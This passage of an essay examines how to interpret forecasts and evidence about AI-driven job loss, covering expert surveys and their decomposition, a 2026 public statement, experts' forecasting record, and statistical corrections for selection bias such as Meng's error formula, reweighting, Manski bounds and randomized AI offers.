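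The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that experts disagree mainly about how AI will progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the total spread of the forecasts into parts, using each respondent's estimates of the chance of rapid progress, the range of outcomes if it happens and the range overall. For labor force participation in 2050, 57% of the spread among economists came from each economist's own uncertainty, 40% from economists expecting different outcomes within the same scenario, and only 0.2% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios are. Among AI specialists, the corresponding shares were 34%, 62% and 0.7%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mostly about the economic effects of AI.

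The percentages overstate the evidence, because disagreement "within the same scenario" includes disagreement unrelated to AI. Suppose two economists both expect rapid progress to lower participation by three percentage points, but one thinks retirement and low immigration will bring the rate down to 57% even without it, and the other thinks 61%. The method counts them as disagreeing about the economy even though they agree about AI's effect on participation.

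The 0.2% is also small partly because the economists don't expect participation to differ much between scenarios. If one economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, and both expect participation of 55% with it and 59% without it, their overall forecasts are 57.4% and 58.6%, only 1.2 points apart. If both expected rapid progress to cut participation to 30%, their forecasts would be 8.7 points apart.

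Karger and colleagues note that two people who both picture "rapid" progress may imagine different machines, one with much better robots than the other. They think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations were fairly consistent. They also say their sample may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations, for whom Cunningham's account may be more accurate.

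A related wording problem affected the institute's other large survey, which tracks experts' views monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results, from 339 experts. The survey asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. titotal pointed out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

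The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to vote for a scenario can differ widely from the probability she gives that scenario. A forecaster who is certain that AI will end up on the border between moderate and rapid progress might expect 45% of the panel to vote "rapid" without thinking there is a 45% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism.

### A statement with more than 200 signatures

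On 13 July 2026 a group called We Must Act Now published a warning about AI and the economy. According to China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026), more than 200 economists and technology specialists signed it, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study found the 19% gap among young workers, helped organise the warning.

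The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity, and call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare.

The statement lacks a survey's list of people asked and its response rate. Two hundred signatures could come from 250 people whom the organisers approached or from 20,000 who saw the text, and they don't show how many people disagreed. Nor can readers work out a forecast from the wording, because someone who puts the chance of mass displacement at 5% can sign a sentence that says "could" as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. Acemoglu, who has predicted very small productivity gains from AI, told reporters that the effect would be very costly for people's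 livelihoods *if* AI did what robots did to manufacturing, in a shorter time.

Yet the statement reached people the survey missed. Two well-known economists gave Karger and colleagues eight hours, while signing the statement took a minute, and a dozen laureates did. The statement is good evidence that serious concern about displacement extends well beyond AI companies, and that prominent economists are willing to sign their names to it. Brynjolfsson said there had been "a notable change in the profession". Checking this would require a survey that asked the same economists the same question twice.

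### How much weight experts deserve

AI specialists know which failures of today's models are likely to disappear in the next ones, and those at AI companies use models the public has not seen. Economists know how earlier technologies spread and how often new work replaced old. A forecast of displacement needs both kinds of knowledge, and few people have much of both. This is a reason to consult both groups, but it leaves open how to combine their answers.

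Experts are also likely to make similar errors, because they read the same papers and attend the same meetings. If 50 specialists rely on one influential forecast, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that forecast. The difference between the three conferences in 2018 suggests that these professional circles can strongly shape opinion. Financial interest is another concern, since employees of AI companies often own shares in them. Karger and colleagues usually group these employees' forecasts with those of policy researchers, so readers can't tell from the main results whether the employees' forecasts differ.

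Nobody has a long record of forecasting job loss from AI. Experts do have a short record on AI itself, and in several cases they expected too little:

- In a survey on AI research, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores may be lower.
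- In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).
- In 2025, the panel put the chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at 60%. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, as DeepTech reported.

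These are striking cases, not a full tally, and an event happening early doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong. A broader test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their predictions on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so the results give no reason to prefer either group.

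Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040, while the public's estimates hardly changed. The experts may not revise their economic forecasts to match. When the institute's panel answered similar questions in February 2026, its members thought rapid AI progress was more likely than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. So if economists are wrong about jobs, better information about AI may not correct their forecasts.

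Forecasters outside the universities already expect more job loss. On the prediction site Metaculus, where anyone can take part, the median forecast in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that American employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. The US government projects growth of about 3% over a decade. In a workforce of 150 million, the difference between 3% growth and a 4% fall is roughly ten million jobs, about as many as Karger's economists expected AI to remove by 2050 if progress is rapid. A typical question on the hub has only 27 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Forecast Statistics Dashboard*, and they chose to take part.

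The two sides barely differ in their forecasts for the next year. In a mid-2026 survey of economists and labour analysts by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the average forecast was for unemployment of about 4.4% in June 2027. The most optimistic quarter of respondents expected it to be near 4%, and the most pessimistic quarter near 4.7%. A result inside that range would fit both the government's projection and the Metaculus forecast that job losses will come mostly after 2030.

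## How to correct for who is reporting

Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of economist who had rarely answered their survey, and the long-run employment forecasts became more extreme. Most evidence about AI and jobs needs some similar correction, but the missing people and the direction of the error vary from case to case. METR (2026) lost the most enthusiastic AI users from its developer trial, which made AI look less useful, while METR's survey a few months later attracted them.

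| Evidence | Who was observed | Who was missing | Likely error | Available correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trial, late 2025 | Developers willing to do half their tasks without AI | The heaviest users, and the tasks that suit AI best | Time savings too small | Higher pay, shorter trials, or comparing two AI models |
| Survey of technical workers, early 2026 | The 2% who replied to emails, and METR's contacts | People with little to report | Gains too large | Paying a random group of non-repliers to answer |
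| Anthropic staff | Employees of a fast-growing AI company | Workers everywhere else | Adoption too fast, job cuts perhaps too few | Asking a national sample the same questions |
| Early-career mathematicians | 268 volunteers | The unworried, and people who had already left | Share of pessimists probably too high | Counting advertised posts |
| Software firms | Firms that track their engineers or bought AI early | Slower adopters | Gains too large | Using adoption dates unrelated to a firm's growth |
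| Chatbot trials | Willing firms and suitable tasks | Most occupations, and most of the working week | Gains too large | Surveying random workplaces and checking pay records |
| Claude's chat logs | One company's users | Non-users and users of other products | Either direction | Reweighting by occupation |
| Workers asked about past job loss | People with jobs | People still out of work | Losses too small | Sampling the unemployed |
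| Payroll records of young workers | Staff of one payroll company's clients | People at small, new firms | Gap perhaps too large | Comparing with household surveys |
| Economists' forecasts | The 3% who finished the questionnaire | Most famous economists | Depends on the question | Reweighting by experience and region |

### Why a bigger survey does not help

An invented workforce of 100,000 people illustrates what each method can do. Of every 1,000 workers, 50 are heavy users who save 50% of their time with AI, 350 are light users who save 5%, and 600 don't use AI and save nothing. The average saving is 4.25% of all working time.

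Researchers invite 10,000 of these workers, picked at random, to answer a questionnaire about AI. 200 reply: 100 heavy users, 80 light users and 20 non-users. They all answer accurately, but their average saving is 27%, more than six times the true figure, because heavy users were 60 times as likely as non-users to reply.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed how to split such an error into three parts. The formula in Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, is:

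sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the time saved varies from worker to worker. ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the amount of time saved. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not.

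In the example, f is 0.002, which makes the middle term 22.3, and σ is 10.8 percentage points. The error is 22.75 points, so ρ must be about 0.095. That would count as a weak correlation in most research, but it is much larger than random sampling typically produces. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the typical size of ρ under random sampling is about one divided by the square root of the population. For 100,000 workers that is about 0.003, a thirtieth of the value for the volunteers.

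Now suppose the researchers invite all 100,000 workers and get 2,000 replies in the same proportions. The average is still 27%. The middle term shrinks from 22.3 to 7, but ρ rises to 0.30 because the extra replies come from the same unrepresentative mix of people. The usual confidence interval, which allows only for chance, narrows from 24–30% to 26–28%, so the researchers become more certain of the same wrong answer. They would have done better to ask one worker picked at random, who in 95 cases out of 100 would answer 0% or 5%, within 4.25 points of the truth.

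Very small correlations matter in large populations. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a survey of the 2016 US election, meaning his voters were very slightly less likely to be in the data. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than answers from about 400 randomly chosen people.

### Reweighting to the workforce

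If the researchers know what shares of the workforce are heavy users, light users and non-users, they can reweight their 200 answers. Heavy users make up half of the replies but 5% of the workforce, so each of their answers gets a weight of 0.1. Each light user's answer gets a weight of 0.875, and each non-user's gets a weight of 6. Reweighting lowers the average from 27% to the true 4.25%.

Real researchers seldom know the number of heavy users, but they usually know the workforce's age, education and occupation. Suppose they know only that half of the invented workforce has desk jobs and half has manual jobs. They get replies from 180 desk workers, who save 29.7% on average, and 20 manual workers, who save 2.5%. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 16%, nearly four times the true figure. The desk workers who replied include a far larger share of heavy users than desk workers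 in general, and weighting by occupation can't correct that.

Reweighting can also increase the error. Suppose desk workers and manual workers each make up half the workforce, and AI saves them 7.5% and 1% on average, so the true overall average is 4.25%. Manual workers report their savings correctly, but the heaviest users at desks are too busy to reply, so the desk workers in the survey average only 5%. If 80% of the replies come from desk workers, the raw average is 4.2%, which is almost right because the surplus of desk workers makes up for the missing heavy users. Reweighting the two groups to half each lowers the estimate to 3%. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, warn that conventional weighting can worsen the bias in this way when pollsters know nothing about the people who didn't reply.

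Pollsters have decades of practice at making samples resemble the population, and elections let them check the results. Even so, *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds that non-response bias remained in a sample-matched poll of the 2024 US presidential election.

Hartley and colleagues found that workers see a 20% chance of losing their job to AI. They weighted the responses by age, sex, education and race, but not by occupation or enthusiasm for AI. Their targets came from official data on people who had jobs in November 2024, so the weights can't make up for the absence of people who had already lost theirs. Yin and Ogut reweighted chat-log scores by dividing them by each occupation's representation, but this doesn't correct for differences within occupations.

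### Bounds

Researchers who can't defend any assumption about the missing people can still calculate the lowest and highest values the data allow. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains that it deals with problems that remain no matter how large the sample is.

In the example, 2% of the invited workers replied, and their average saving was 27%. If the other 98% could be saving anywhere from nothing to 50%, the average for everyone invited lies between 0.5% and 49.5%. That range is nearly useless, but a survey with a 2% reply rate can't narrow it without further assumptions.

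Election polls have the same problem. Dominitz and Manski examined a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, for which pollsters called more than 113,000 people and 1,532 answered. The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski's formula, which allows for any possible preferences among the people who didn't answer, gives a margin of about 49 points.

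The main objection to bounds is their width. The statistician William Cochran considered using bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because the results were often too cautious, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). In METR's first developer trial, developers did each task only once, so Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, can calculate only that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

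Bounds become more useful when researchers add assumptions one at a time and see how far each narrows the range. Suppose reweighting shows that workers save an average of 4.25% today, and researchers want a figure for the future. If non-users, who are 60% of the workforce, could one day save anything from 0% to 50%, they could add up to 30 points, so the future average lies between 4.25% and 34.25%.

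Of the 60,000 non-users, 40,000 have manual jobs. If AI could never save those workers more than 5% of their time, the upper limit would fall to 16.25%. Better robots could make that assumption false. Both limits also assume that light users will keep saving 5% of their time and heavy users 50%, and either figure could change.

Manski calls the use of untenable assumptions to extend a result "wishful extrapolation". Forecasters risk it if they apply the heavy users' 50% figure to everyone, or if they assume that non-users will never save anything. Manski suggests that researchers choose such assumptions partly because the public and other scientists reward definite answers.

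### Offering AI at random

An experiment can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. Researchers offer AI to randomly chosen workers, who can then decide whether to use it.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment with 5,940 customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen 2,895 of them saw replies suggested by an AI assistant, which they could send, edit or ignore. On an average day these agents used a suggestion in about 29% of their chats, but 18% of them never used one.

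Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% on average. Assuming access matters only when agents use the suggestions, Ni and colleagues estimate that an agent who went from using none to using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%. The larger figure describes only agents who used AI because they had access, so it isn't evidence of how the assistant would have affected the 18% who ignored it.

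Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings used the assistant most, and weaker agents also benefited most. Among the top-rated fifth of agents, AI lowered ratings and led more customers to come back with the same problem. The average effect among users would therefore be a poor guide to what happens if a manager makes everyone use the tool.

Other experiments have the same limit. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), more than 90% of the workers given a Microsoft Copilot licence tried it, but many didn't use it regularly, and some people in the comparison group obtained licences anyway. The Danish comparison of employers that did and didn't encourage chatbots also describes only workers whose behaviour the encouragement changed.

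Suppose researchers offer free AI and training to a random group of non-users in the invented workforce. One in ten accepts, and those who do save 10% of their time. Making the same offer to every non-user would raise the workforce's average time savings from 4.25% to 4.85%. The potential savings of the nine in ten who declined are as uncertain as before, so the upper limit for the future falls only from 34.25% to 31.85%.

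### Models of self-selection

Economists also use people's choices as evidence about what they would gain. In 1951 A. D. Roy described an imaginary community where people hunt or fish, whichever pays them better. The fishermen's catch doesn't show what the hunters would catch if they switched, since the hunters may have chosen hunting because they fish badly.

Bick and colleagues' rule for who adopts AI is a version of the same idea. If every worker in the invented workforce would use AI as soon as it saved 5% of her time, then it would save each non-user less than 5%, and the upper limit drops from 34.25% to 7.25%. This assumption narrows the range more than any other in the example.

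The 7.25% limit holds only if non-users are free to choose AI and judge its gain correctly. A pharmacy assistant whose employer bans chatbots might save as much time as any heavy user if allowed to use them. The survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* suggests that usefulness isn't the only thing that affects who uses AI. Motivated workers are more likely to use it, and a gap in use between men and women remains among people with similar occupations, incomes and education. The limit also applies only to today's AI, since a better model could save the same person 20%.

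James Heckman developed a related method in the 1970s. Researchers estimate each person's chance of appearing in the data and use it to adjust for differences between the people who appear and those who don't. To do this reliably, they need something that affects who takes part without affecting what those people would report, such as the random prizes in the Danish survey. If larger prizes bring in more reluctant people and the average saving falls, researchers can estimate how low it would be among people whom no prize persuaded. METR could have done something similar by randomly offering some developers $50 an hour and others $150, instead of cutting everyone's pay at once.

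Without such a variable, the correction depends on an assumed distribution of time savings, usually a bell curve. A bell curve would be badly wrong for the invented workforce, where 60% of people save nothing and 5% save half of their time.

### Records, applicants and people who lost their jobs

Linking answers to official records, as the Danish study did, avoids some of these problems, but records have gaps too. Meng notes that US wage records kept for unemployment insurance cover more than 90% of the workforce but leave out federal employers. Most records also don't show who uses AI, so researchers still need a survey or usage data to connect a change in pay or hours to AI.

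Counting people who have already lost their jobs requires a different sample, because a survey of current workers misses them. Suppose the invented workforce used to have 101,000 people, and employers replaced 1,000 of them with AI. AI now does all of their former work, so counting each of them as a 100% saving raises the average from 4.25% for the remaining 100,000 to 5.2% for all 101,000. A survey of only the remaining workers would miss nearly a fifth of the total saving.

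Researchers could use unemployment claims or employers' lists of former staff to find people who have lost jobs. People who were never hired are harder to find, but lists of applicants include them. Researchers could compare everyone who applied for junior posts at a group of firms in 2022 with everyone who applied in 2026, checking what share of each group was working in the same field a year later. This would measure the loss of openings better than its cause, and it would miss anyone who had stopped applying.

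### From time saved to jobs lost

The example so far assumes that workers know how much time they save. Meng's formula also assumes accurate answers, a limitation that Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) raise in *Big data, big problems*, in defence of a large Covid-19 survey. Reweighting can make a sample more representative, but it doesn't correct wrong answers.

There is little evidence on how much to discount reported gains. In May 2026 METR knew of only one study that had compared reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure, its own first trial, which found the 40-point error. A newer experiment, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), tested simple tasks that take about a minute and a half. Participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, and it saved 7.5. They estimated their time without AI to within about five seconds, but expected to finish in 43 seconds with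 AI and took 86. Trying AI first did not correct the error, and people who had used it were more likely to believe that it made the tasks faster.

Even an accurately timed saving can overstate the total time saved if work moves to somebody else. Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. The tool saves time overall only if correcting each error takes less than 600 minutes. In 2025 OpenAI announced that its models could do a set of professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Its paper on those tasks reported that GPT-5's speed-up was between 1.12 and 1.39 times after counting the time an expert spent reviewing the output and redoing whatever failed.

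These results don't give a single discount for all work. Halving the reported savings is a simple compromise, but it still assumes a much smaller error than either experiment found. The table uses 0.2 and 0.8 for p, the share of saved hours that employers turn into fewer jobs, because these are the ends of the range suggested by the rough calculations from young workers' employment and from economists' forecasts.

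| | Today | Future, if non-users could save 0% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average among volunteers | 27% | – |
| After reweighting | 4.25% | 4.25% to 34.25% |
| After halving self-reports | 2.1% | 2.1% to 17.1% |
| Jobs lost per 1,000 if p is 0.2 | 4 | 4 to 34 |
| Jobs lost per 1,000 if p is 0.8 | 17 | 17 to 137 |

A forecaster who used the volunteers' 27% without correcting it and assumed a p of one would predict 270 lost jobs per thousand. The corrected figure for today is between 4 and 17 per thousand. Meng and Chen's wider range for p also includes values that would mean AI has added jobs.

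The future range is much wider, mostly because of the non-users. Moving them from 0% to 50% multiplies the average saving by eight, while the choice of p changes job losses by a factor of four and the discount changes them by a factor of two. Reweighting can correct an estimate for today, but a forecast also depends on whether other workers will become like the heavy users, which researchers can't learn from today's answers however they weight them.

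### Whether later users gain as much as earlier ones

The most relevant evidence would compare people and firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later. Agyekum (2026) points out in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* that large forecasts of AI's effect on productivity assume early adopters' gains will extend roughly proportionally to everyone else, and proposes a way to test this with Canadian records.

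The method ranks firms by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of their payroll that went to occupations suited to AI, measured before ChatGPT existed. Suppose 20% of firms in one group adopt AI and the group's productivity rises by 2%. In the next, more exposed group, 30% adopt it and productivity rises by 2.5%. The first group's adopters gained about 10% each (2 ÷ 0.2). The extra adopters in the second group account for only half a percentage point, or about 5% each (0.5 ÷ 0.1), so gains are shrinking as adoption spreads. The calculation assumes that exposure affects productivity only through the use of AI. Agyekum tested the method on 20,000 simulated firms and found that it detects shrinking gains when they exist, but he has not yet applied it to real firms.

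Evidence from real firms and workers is indirect and conflicting. The first American public companies to adopt ChatGPT were larger and more highly valued than average, and relied more on assets such as software and patents, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026). If those traits also help a company use AI well, later adopters will gain less, as later sites did in Allcott's energy programme. At Alibaba, however, the weaker agents gained most, as weaker workers did in several other studies listed by Cruces and colleagues. If weaker workers are also slower to adopt AI, as people with less education are, some non-users could gain more than today's users do.

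People who don't use AI now may also not take it up later. Hartley and colleagues found that the share of American workers using generative AI rose sharply in early 2025 and then levelled off at between 35% and 40%, while Google searches for ChatGPT and Gemini declined. But official figures that Agyekum cites show that the share of Canadian businesses using AI rose from 6.1% in spring 2024 to 19.2% two years later. Small effects so far could mean that AI does little for most people, or that employers have yet to reorganise their work around it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think slow adjustment is a likely reason that effects are smaller in employment data than in experiments.

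Comparing adoption dates alone isn't enough, because later adopters start with better models and earlier ones have more experience. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by repeating the random offer to non-users every year. Suppose three in ten accept next time, up from one in ten, and save 20% of their time. The invented workforce's future range would then run from 7.85% to 28.85%, and the rise in the lower limit would be direct evidence that some non-users are becoming more like the heavy users.
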